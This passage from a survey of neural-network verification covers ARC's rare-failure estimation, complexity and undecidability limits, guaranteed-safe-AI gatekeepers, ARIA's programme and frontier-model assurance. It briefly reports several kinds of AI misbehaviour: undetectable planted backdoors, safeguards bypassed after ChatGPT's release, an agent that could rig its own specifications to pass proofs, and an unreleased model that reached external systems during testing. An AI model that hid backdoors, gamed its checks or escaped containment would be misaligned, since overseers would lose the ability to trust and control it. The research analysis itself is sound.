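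Later work covers networks with ReLU layers, though still on small tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies 100 networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The main proof method gave an accuracy bound near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest, many of which did not fit the proposed explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the ReLU layer in networks that add numbers as on a clock face. It treats the layer as approximating an integral, to avoid listing the layer's output for every input.

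*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explores proofs based on crosscoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts, but leaves a formal compact proof to future work. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024), a mathematics research organisation, list exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem.

### Estimating rare failures from the weights

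N samples can't distinguish failure rates far below 1/N. With a million samples, rates of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ both almost always produce zero failures. Wu and Hilton make this point in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate such rates from the weights more accurately than sampling can, without proving that the estimate is right. Developers could then train a model to lower its estimated rate of catastrophic failure, even if no test had produced such a failure.

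*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe rate is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly three million samples, while observing one catastrophe takes about 10¹⁸. But the estimate depends on the assumption of independence. If the conditions always occur together, the true rate is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

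ARC's main technique so far, cumulant propagation, starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate cumulants layer by layer, ignoring those above a chosen order. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order ones are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum z has a standard normal distribution, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. It would typically take about 21,000 samples to estimate this average to within 1%.

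Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested this on ReLU networks with random weights, Gaussian inputs and 256 neurons per layer (*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, 2026). With the same amount of computation, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that included fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The researchers also proved that, for polynomial activation functions and a fixed depth, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width, provided the required error is small enough.

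The method did especially well on rare events. In one experiment, the event was a final neuron's weighted sum exceeding 3. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would nearly always have included no such event.

These guarantees depend on the weights being random, which they no longer are after training. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable once training begins.

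ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, would cover trained networks too. Roughly, it holds that every architecture has an estimator that can match sampling in the same running time, given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and people don't have to understand it.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning it may not assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose it runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and the output is 1 each time. If its initial guess for the average was 0 and it has no explanation for these results, its new estimate is only 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would give 1. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the conjecture isn't yet a precise mathematical statement. Even if the conjecture is true, it would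 guarantee only that the estimator can match sampling. ARC expects to do much better on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit, but it hasn't shown this yet.

Someone also has to find the explanation. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code efficiently reveals nothing beyond its input-output behavior. Scrambled weights could therefore defeat any analysis that starts from the finished network. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes watching the training process and recording structure as it forms. Its author, an ARC researcher, admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. ARC's executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet" in *returning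 to arc*.

### What works on a large language model

Statistical testing already works on any language model. Generating three million answers of 500 tokens each would cost $15,000 at $10 per million tokens. Recognizing failures is harder. If an automated grader misses a random 10% of them, the tester needs 3.3 million clean runs instead of three million. If the grader always misses a certain kind of failure, the test puts no limit on how often that kind occurs.

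Some methods for estimating rare events also run on language models, but for very simple events. Wu and Hilton studied the probability that a model ranks a particular token as the most likely to come next. A summary of a talk by Hilton, *Low probability estimation*, reports that methods using the model's internals beat ordinary sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is about estimating probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Its method divides the path to a rare event into levels, each fairly likely once an input has reached the previous level. Nine levels with a probability of 1/10 each give 10⁻⁹, and a few thousand samples per level might be enough to estimate that probability. But the method needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to the event. For a model with a secret eight-letter trigger, a string with seven correct letters may score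 no higher than any other.

Randomized smoothing needs a fixed set of answers to vote on, so it suits a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless better than a model that writes text. Gaussian noise doesn't suit words, but the filter can label many random selections of the prompt's words, and the majority label becomes the final answer. Levine and Feizi developed this approach for images in 2020. Suppose a prompt has 100 words, each selection contains 10 of them, and an attacker replaces any three words in the prompt. About 27% of the selections then contain a replaced word. If the filter labeled at least 78% of the original selections as harmful, the majority label is still harmful after the attack. However, the filter has to detect harm from a tenth of the words, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt.

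Compact proofs and cumulant propagation are not ready for large language models. The compact proofs so far cover toy tasks in which the right answer is formally defined, and "harmless" has no such definition. Cumulant propagation would have to work on trained transformers and on the prompts people write, and ARC lists both as open problems.

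## What follows from worst-case hardness, and what does not?

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm decides every safety question about ReLU networks. It may still be possible to verify a useful network, because the theorem is about how running time grows over an infinite collection of networks, including some that are unlikely to be built in practice. A developer has one network of a fixed size, usually produced by training, and could have chosen a different one.

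### Growth rates and fixed sizes

The theorem can't imply that any particular network is hard, because there are only finitely many instances of any fixed size, and a table of answers could in principle settle all of them. It also gives no running time for the hardest network of a given size. For n = 10,000, an exponential algorithm that takes 1.001ⁿ steps needs only about 22,000 steps, while a polynomial algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps needs 10⁴⁰.

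The Exponential Time Hypothesis also doesn't determine how hard verification is at a given network size. It implies a lower bound on worst-case running time of the form 2^(cN) for N ReLU neurons, where c is an unknown positive constant. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, 2^(cN) is about a billion if c is 0.1 and a 91-digit number if c is 1.

Hard instances may also be rare. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world, Heuristica, where P ≠ NP but every NP problem is easy on average for any realistic source of instances. Most cryptographers doubt that we live in it, because secure encryption would be impossible there, but nobody has ruled it out.

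### Networks that a developer can choose

The theorem implies that every fast algorithm fails on some network. A developer needs only one useful network on which one algorithm succeeds.

TLLVerifyBench, one of the competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, consists of networks whose structure is known to allow fast verification. These two-level lattice networks arrange a list of linear functions in groups, take the smallest value in each group, and output the largest of these minimums. The output exceeds a limit c exactly when every function in at least one group exceeds c at the same input. For each group, this condition is a system of linear inequalities, so solving one linear program per group determines whether the output ever exceeds c. The benchmark's networks have at most 64 groups, although the largest has 67 million parameters, many of them zero, when written as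 an ordinary fully connected network.

Every ReLU network has an equivalent network in this form, but the equivalent may need exponentially many groups, so the trick doesn't make the general problem easy. A developer who starts with a lattice network avoids the conversion but gives up the functions that need too many groups. Certified training similarly sacrifices some accuracy. The hardness theorem gives no estimate of either loss.

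### What happened with SAT solvers

People who doubt that NP-completeness matters in practice often point to SAT, the general form of 3-SAT. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, note that modern solvers routinely handle formulas from hardware and software verification with millions of variables and clauses.

Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses the value of one variable at a time and works out the consequences. For example, if all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true. When the guesses make a clause false, the solver identifies which guesses caused the conflict and adds a clause that forbids that combination. It then goes back and tries something else.

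Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, measured how the solving time grows. They took 766 circuits from a standard benchmark suite and asked whether each one could first reach a bad state at step K. As K rises from 1 to 100, this gives a family of ever larger formulas for each circuit. They fitted curves to the solving times, once for a solver with clause learning and once for an older type without it:

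| Solver | Linear growth | Polynomial | Exponential | Unclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With clause learning | 333 | 268 | 148 | 17 |
| Without clause learning | 169 | 272 | 236 | 89 |

NP-completeness predicts little about how the time grows for these circuits. With clause learning, the time grew linearly for 43% of them and exponentially for 19%, though these labels record which curve fits best and aren't proven growth rates. Zhang's team found no obvious difference in form between the two kinds of circuit. For one circuit, the time grew exponentially at odd values of K and linearly at even ones.

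Researchers still can't fully explain SAT solvers' successes on industrial formulas. One popular explanation was community structure, meaning that the formulas' variables fall into clusters with few links between them. But Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, proved that SAT remains NP-hard for such formulas, and Zhang and colleagues found the structure in both easy and hard circuits.

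Singh and colleagues propose another explanation, the proofdoor. Suppose we split a formula into chunks, such as one for each step of the circuit. After each chunk, the solver only has to keep a summary of what it has proved about the variables that later chunks share. If every summary is short and each chunk has a simple enough structure, there is a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, and an idealized solver can find it. Zhang and colleagues report that these summaries usually stay small on the easy circuits and grow exponentially on the hard ones. However, they could compute the most demanding kind of summary for only 60 of the 333 easy circuits and 28 of the 148 hard ones. The two papers also share an author.

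These solvers can fail on small formulas. One classic example encodes the claim that 31 pigeons fit into 30 holes with no two sharing a hole. The claim is obviously false and the formula has only 930 variables, but the proofs that CDCL solvers construct for such formulas grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. Branch and bound fails in much the same way on the network whose inputs add up to n/2.

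### Where the comparison breaks down

The success of SAT solvers shows that an NP-complete problem can still be manageable on many instances that people care about. It is weaker evidence that certifying trained networks will be manageable too.

Engineers design circuits in parts that they understand separately, and each clause of the resulting formula usually mentions only a few variables. In a fully connected network, a neuron can depend on every neuron in the previous layer, and ordinary training doesn't aim to produce parts that a verifier could analyze separately. The order of a formula's clauses also matters. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the clauses and literals of the easy formulas and reversed a few signs, solving time rose by 738% on average.

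Another difference is that a SAT solver's deductions are exact, while a network verifier usually works with relaxations that become looser from layer to layer, so fixing the state of one neuron may settle nothing about the others. One could treat each layer as a chunk and summarize the values it can produce. A convex set is a manageable summary, but in Mao and colleagues' example every convex summary includes the point (1, 1), which the proof has to exclude. An exact summary may need a separate piece for every activation pattern.

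Some methods from SAT solving do carry over, such as learning from failed cases. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses what was learned in one query in later ones. If a verifier has ruled out a combination of neuron states on one box of inputs, it can also rule out that combination on any smaller box inside the first. *PICID* notes that most current verifiers don't separate logical search from linear arithmetic, and that doing so would let them use modern SAT solvers directly. Verifiers may have room to improve here, but nobody has shown that the gains would be as large as those in SAT solving.

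### Hard networks by accident and by design

No theorem shows that training produces networks that are easy to verify, and Soltanalian's result on random noise doesn't show that trained networks are hard to verify. In experiments, verifiers now settle every ACAS Xu question but certify almost no images for De Palma's adversarially trained teachers. A timeout shows only that one method didn't finish in the time allowed, and some ACAS Xu questions once timed out too.

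It isn't clear what a typical instance would be. Ladner and colleagues report the ReluSplitter team's finding that many existing benchmark questions are too easy or too hard to tell verifiers apart. The CORA team warns that a single question can take several days.

A person can also build a hard instance on purpose. One example is a network that multiplies two 1,024-bit numbers, given as 2,048 inputs of 0 or 1. ReLU gadgets can do the arithmetic with a few million neurons if connections may skip layers, and the V-shaped gadget excludes fractional inputs. Let N be the product of two secret primes of this length. The property to verify is that the network never outputs N when the first number is at most L. Anyone with a fast verifier for such properties could find the smaller prime in about a thousand queries by halving the range for L each time. No publicly known method can factor numbers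 the size of N in a reasonable time on today's computers. This argument shows hardness at a fixed size, which P ≠ NP alone cannot do, but it depends on the belief that factoring is hard.

Hardness that someone builds in deliberately matters most when a network's supplier wants to hide something in it. Goldwasser and co-authors prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain planted backdoors. Wurm points out that his worst-case theorem on triggers neither implies this result nor follows from it. Kaneko argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) that backdoors lack this cryptographic protection against detection if the attacker can install them only through the labels of poisoned training data.

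When a network is too hard to verify, a sound verifier returns "unknown" or runs out of time. It doesn't issue a false certificate unless it has a bug or a rounding error. A buyer who accepts only certified networks is therefore protected from the failures the certificate rules out, even if the buyer can't detect backdoors. But if no efficient method can tell backdoored networks from clean ones, an efficient certifier that always rejects backdoored networks must almost always reject clean ones too.

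### From NP-complete to infeasible

NP-completeness alone does not show that checking alignment is infeasible, though some papers on AI safety draw that conclusion. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, considers whether an AI system can check that it has interpreted its instructions consistently. In a simplified model, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and the question is whether some choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints. Young reports a proof that this problem is NP-complete and calls it "a provably intractable barrier". But nobody has proved that NP-complete problems are intractable, and even if they are, the difficulty depends on the size of the problem. With 30 ambiguous terms there are about a billion combinations, which an ordinary computer can try one by one.

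Young also infers that any practical system that makes such judgments quickly must use heuristics rather than complete verification. SAT solvers are a counterexample, since they use heuristics to decide what to try next but give an exact answer when they finish.

### Rice's theorem

Other arguments start from undecidability. Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as "returns 0 on every input". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

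*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. Suppose an algorithm could decide the property, and suppose a program that never returns anything lacks it. Let q be a function that has the property. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w and, if that run ends, computes q on its own input. The new program has the property exactly when M halts on w, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. If a program that never returns anything has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

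The proof of Rice's theorem constructs a new program that must be able to run an arbitrary program M for as long as M takes. A single pass through a ReLU network, or through a transformer with a fixed context length, stops after a limited number of operations, so it can't do this for every M. Brute force can decide the network's safety questions, though it may take an absurd amount of computation. Rice's theorem doesn't address how much computation a decidable question requires.

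The theorem does apply to the class of all systems that run a model in a loop with unlimited memory. Even there, it only rules out an algorithm that works for every system, so programmers can still prove that a particular sorting program always returns a sorted list. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no single method can check every model, and conclude that developers should use architectures that guarantee alignment and always halt.

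Some traits fall outside Rice's theorem because they concern how a program runs. We can decide whether a program stops within 1,000 steps on a given input by running it for 1,000 steps. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that we can't use the theorem to determine in general whether traits such as being moral or contained are decidable.

### Agarwal's trilemma

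The preprint *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines hardness, undecidability and the limits of testing in one argument about procedures that classify an AI system as "aligned" or "unaligned". A procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. According to the preprint's trilemma, no procedure has all three properties, but any two are possible together. An exponential-time complete verifier is sound and complete, bound propagation is sound and tractable, and a procedure that always answers "aligned" is complete and tractable.

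The paper's first theorem is that no sound and complete procedure can be tractable. For ReLU networks, this restates the known hardness of verification and depends on P ≠ NP. For systems that can simulate any program, it is Rice's theorem. Agarwal presents both as established results and acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't cover deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite precision.

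If P ≠ NP, the first theorem already proves the trilemma. The second theorem is supposed to give an independent reason for it that would hold even if P = NP. A tractable procedure has time to run the system on only finitely many inputs. For any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same outputs. The procedure must therefore give both systems the same verdict, so it is either unsound or incomplete.

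The last step works only if the procedure gets all its information about a system by running it. Agarwal's definitions don't require this. The two systems have different weights, so a procedure that reads the weights may be able to tell them apart.

In the paper's own example, the system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 for every input above θ and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if θ ≤ 0.05. Agarwal observes that θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same outputs except on inputs between these two values, so tests elsewhere can't distinguish them. But a verifier that reads θ only needs to compare it with 0.05.

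In this example, a verifier that can only query the system can soundly certify almost every aligned system if it knows that the limit is 0.05. It runs the system on the input 0.05 and certifies it if the output is 1, which happens exactly when θ < 0.05. The only aligned system it rejects is the one with θ = 0.05. The paper's lower bound on the number of wrongly rejected systems rules out this test because the limit is chosen after the verifier has fixed its queries.

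The claim that the second theorem holds even if P = NP is false for verifiers that read the weights. If P = NP, then coNP also equals P, so some polynomial-time algorithm would decide every safety question about ReLU networks with linear properties, making it sound, complete and tractable. The theorem does hold for an auditor who can only query the system, because unsafe behavior can lie between the queried inputs, just as a narrow spike could lie between the 21 test points.

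Agarwal also tests the trilemma on a trained network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 32 neurons. The property requires an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. Interval arithmetic proved this on a box covering 49% of the region, but failed on boxes covering 64% or more. The paper treats the failure as confirmation of the second theorem. But interval arithmetic uses the network's weights, and its proof on the smaller box covers infinitely many inputs. It fails on the larger boxes either because its bounds are loose or because the network is unsafe there. With two inputs, 32 neurons create at most 529 regions, so solving at most 529 linear programs would determine whether the property holds for all inputs between 0.5 and 1.

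*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the worst-case hardness result to support the claim that alignment isn't solvable, but adds that such results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

Agarwal accepts that, without completeness, some networks can still be certified soundly and quickly. The trilemma doesn't limit how many. It allows a sound, fast certifier that rejects every network, and it also allows one that certifies nearly all the safe networks developers produce. If a certifier rejects a network, the developer can change the network and try again.

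## Can frontier AI be assured by verification despite the lower bounds?

Nobody can prove much about a frontier model's behavior on every input, but the most ambitious approaches to guaranteeing AI safety mostly don't require such a proof. They rely instead on a proof about a smaller object, such as a program the model has written, a plan it proposes, or a gatekeeper that controls which of its outputs take effect. A capable AI system would search for the proof, and a simple program would check it.

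### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the best-known version. Their co-authors include Clark Barrett, one of the researchers behind Reluplex. A guaranteed safe system in their sense has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
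- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The verifier may supply a proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or sometimes only an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation.

Proving robustness around an image requires no world model, because robustness concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. Proving that a system will "never give advice that gets someone injured" requires assumptions about what people do with the advice. Those assumptions may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

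The main argument for the approach is that testing can't justify high confidence in a system that attackers will probe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later helped reduce the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

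In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a related scheme called provably compliant systems. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, engineers would build larger systems from sensors, memory and processors that provably meet their specifications. Possible products include DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace some neural networks with ordinary software that does the same job and is easier to verify.

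### A proof that ignores the network

Suppose a neural network drives a car toward a stationary obstacle. The distance to the obstacle is d, the speed is v, and full braking slows the car by b metres per second every second. The car can stop in time if

d ≥ v²/(2b).

Every half second, the network issues a command and a monitor calculates whether the car could still stop in time after carrying it out. If so, the car follows the command; otherwise, it brakes fully.

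Suppose b = 8 m/s², the car is travelling at 20 m/s, and the network outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². In half a second the car would travel 10.25 metres and reach 21 m/s, and it would need another 27.6 metres to stop. The monitor allows this if the obstacle is 50 metres away. At 35 metres, it rejects the acceleration and the car brakes instead, stopping in 25 metres.

The proof of safety is short. Any command the monitor allows leaves enough room to stop. During full braking, each metre the car travels shortens its stopping distance by a metre, so there is still enough room. A car that starts with enough room therefore always has enough. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it holds even if the network has a trillion parameters or a planted backdoor.

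Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a self-driving car that uses monitors and a backup system in a similar way. They don't require the AI system to be interpretable, as long as the verifier can show that its output is acceptable.

### Which lower bounds remain

The monitor is easy to verify because the worst case has a simple formula, but other small objects can be hard to verify. For example, the world model could be a ReLU network that takes unknown facts about the world as inputs and outputs the damage that a single fixed plan would cause. Proving that the damage stays below a limit, whatever the facts are, is the same safety problem. The world model could even be the network s built from a 3-SAT formula.

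| Object | Question | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed plan, with a ReLU network as the world model | Is it safe whatever the unknown facts are? | coNP-complete |
| A choice of plan, made of yes-or-no decisions | Is some plan safe whatever the facts are? | Σ₂-complete |
| A filter that is a small ReLU network | Does it block every input in a given box? | coNP-complete, even with one hidden layer |
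| A program with unlimited time and memory | Does it always return a correct result? | undecidable |

(The Σ₂ result follows from the same kind of reduction as the one for backdoor triggers, with the plan in place of the patch.)

The lower bounds apply to procedures that must settle every instance, which a gatekeeper doesn't have to do. It can require a safety proof with each plan or program and reject anything that arrives without one. If NP ≠ coNP, some safe plans have no short proof, but the AI system only has to find one useful plan that has one. Similarly, Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that decides safety for every program, but the system only has to find one useful program with a proof. The drawback is that the gatekeeper will also reject some safe and useful plans.

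### The case against: models and data

Critics of these proposals see computation as a smaller problem than modeling. A proof applies to a mathematical model, and nobody has one that is accurate enough for most of the harms people fear from AI.

On a wet road, the car's b might be 4 instead of 8, and stopping from 20 m/s would take 50 metres. A monitor that assumes b = 8 and starts to brake at 35 metres would let the car hit the obstacle at about 40 km/h. The theorem is still true, but it assumes stronger braking than the wet road allows. The monitor also needs a measurement of the distance d, perhaps from a camera and another neural network.

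Engineers today usually use formal verification to support much narrower claims than the safety of a whole system. Self-driving cars don't come with a proof that they will never crash. Engineers did verify software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the guarantee covered flaws in the program, not the physics of the landing or a defective transistor.

Biology is much harder to model than a car. Proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one exceptionally simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Even a perfect model would need data on the state of the body it describes. That data is scarce, and AI systems that are good at proving theorems don't supply it.

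Even a correct proof applies only to the system it describes, so an inspector would have to confirm that the circuits in use match that description and that nobody has altered them. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't easily tell which model is answering.

### What proponents reply

Many of the proposals involve proving narrower properties than critics suppose. A DNA synthesizer can compare each order with a list of known pathogens, and proving that it always refuses a match doesn't require a model of the human body, though the proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. Proponents also say they want to design systems that can be verified, rather than verify existing ones. Certified training is based on the same idea.

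A world model can also be cautious instead of precise. The car's monitor could assume b = 4 in all weather, which makes the car brake earlier than necessary on dry roads. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that allows a set of possible behaviors and a proof that covers all of them. This works if the set is small enough that something useful can be proved. If the model allows pedestrians to do anything, the car may be safe only when it is parked.

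Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the specification is supposed to prevent. Their better argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

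Online debate has narrowed the disagreement. One can hope to prove that a program never leaks its keys, whatever messages it receives. Proving that a program never harms any other system is much harder, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The proof would need a model of every system the program might contact. Proponents in that debate said they aimed to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, not to prove that a brain-like AI always acts safely. Critics answered that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere, and proponents agreed that this could be a serious problem.

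### Can people write harm down as a condition?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything people might want in every context). Engineers routinely write specifications for limited properties, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region. "The chatbot never gives harmful advice" is much harder to specify, because harm depends on countless facts and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs from its weights.

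A specification that uses a simpler condition as a proxy for harm may fail when a capable AI system optimizes against it. If a gatekeeper accepts any plan that provably meets the specification, an AI system that searches through many plans may find one that meets it and is still harmful. More capable AI systems therefore need more accurate specifications.

The 2026 evidence comes from cryptography, where security is comparatively easy to specify because researchers have worked on the definitions for decades. In November, Google DeepMind announced a proof about libsignal, the code behind the Signal messenger's encryption. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that people and AI models wrote the specifications together, human experts reviewed every one, and AI agents then produced the proofs. The project took four weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical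 proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes the researchers' conclusion that once proofs are easy to produce, "the hard question is what to prove", and most of their effort went into the specifications.

Even this specification leaves a lot out. Tom's Hardware notes that the proof probably wouldn't catch extra code in the app that copied a user's messages. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the proof assumes the low-level cryptographic components are correct.

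Verification carries a further risk if an AI system also writes the specification. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that verified existing libraries within hours once people had supplied high-level contracts and a trusted library of facts. The paper warns that when an agent writes the specifications too, a successful check doesn't establish that the agent kept the intended claim. For example, it could make a theorem easy to prove by adding an assumption that is never true in practice.

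### Does a guarded system stay useful?

A gatekeeper that blocks everything is easy to verify, so the question is how much useful work gets through. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test this in a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could be valuable under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers.

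ARIA changed the Safeguarded AI programme before it could answer the question. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. According to the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA dropped its planned second round of physical applications, such as control systems. It had worked on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, which it now considers false. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects on AI-written proofs about software and hardware.

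This shows a practical obstacle for guarded systems, which have to compete with unguarded ones that users can already get. It doesn't show that guarded systems are useless, because ARIA cancelled much of the test. One smaller project, on pharmaceutical supply chains, has continued. Its team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes, and is still developing and testing its tools with industrial partners.

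Requiring proofs for an AI system's outputs probably limits its usefulness more on some tasks than on others. A system that may only output programs with proofs is still useful for programming, but a chatbot that may only output provably harmless sentences might say very little.

### Do proofs stay short at scale?

Software proofs are long, but their length doesn't seem to explode. *SafeJIT* (2026) reports about 485,000 lines of proof, written in the proof language Lean, for 6,500 lines of C. That is about 75 lines of proof per line of code, but the total includes separate proofs for two types of processor. An earlier, simpler version needed 45 lines of proof per line of code, and the proof grew fastest when the developers added optimizations.

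Individual proofs can stay short because programmers divide software into functions and prove each one separately. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines. Only 14 of the proofs were longer than 500 lines, and the longest was 1,100 lines.

The Signal proof is much larger, at about 6.5 million lines. Nobody has to read most of it, since Lean checks each step. According to Libnanews, people have to trust some 26,000 lines, or one in 250, that contain the specifications and describe how the processor works.

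Checkers can handle even longer proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The organization that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the result. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, is small, but Lean has had bugs, so researchers can run a proof through several independently written kernels.

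These successes support the idea that an untrusted AI system can find proofs for a simple checker. ARIA had come to expect this by 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency stopped selecting a team to build specialized AI for the programme because he expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway.

There are also reasons for caution. Lean developers (2026) state in slides that one standard technique, which turns code and its specification into a list of statements to prove, "has not scaled so far" in proof assistants. Cryptographic code is also unusually well suited to verification because it is compact and has precise specifications.

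Above all, these proofs apply to software with separate parts, which trained networks usually lack. Ammann acknowledges that proving directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. The programme's alternative is a neural certificate, a second network that makes the proof easier.

If a system's state x is halved at every step, then V(x) = |x| falls at every step unless x is already 0, so the state approaches 0 from any starting point. Checking a single step is therefore enough to show what happens over an unlimited run. For a complicated system, developers can train a network to serve as V.

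A certificate avoids the undecidable question about unlimited runs, but a verifier still has to check that V decreases from every state in the region. If the controller and V are both ReLU networks, this check is coNP-complete in general. The networks in cersyve, the competition's benchmark of such certificates, are tiny. A certificate helps when the controller is small or both networks were trained to be easy to verify, but it doesn't make a frontier model verifiable.

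### What assurance rests on now

For frontier models, developers rely mainly on testing, training and containment. Some researchers want developers to combine the evidence in a safety case, a practice from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument can include a formal proof but doesn't need one.

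According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies typically call for evaluations during training and before and after deployment. In December 2025, OpenAI described its strategy as a "layered safety stack" that included training models to respond safely to harmful requests (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight. None of these measures is a proof about what a model does on every input.

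Containment is the most natural target for formal proof, because a sandbox is ordinary software with a fairly clear specification. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing. ARIA now funds work on containing AI agents.

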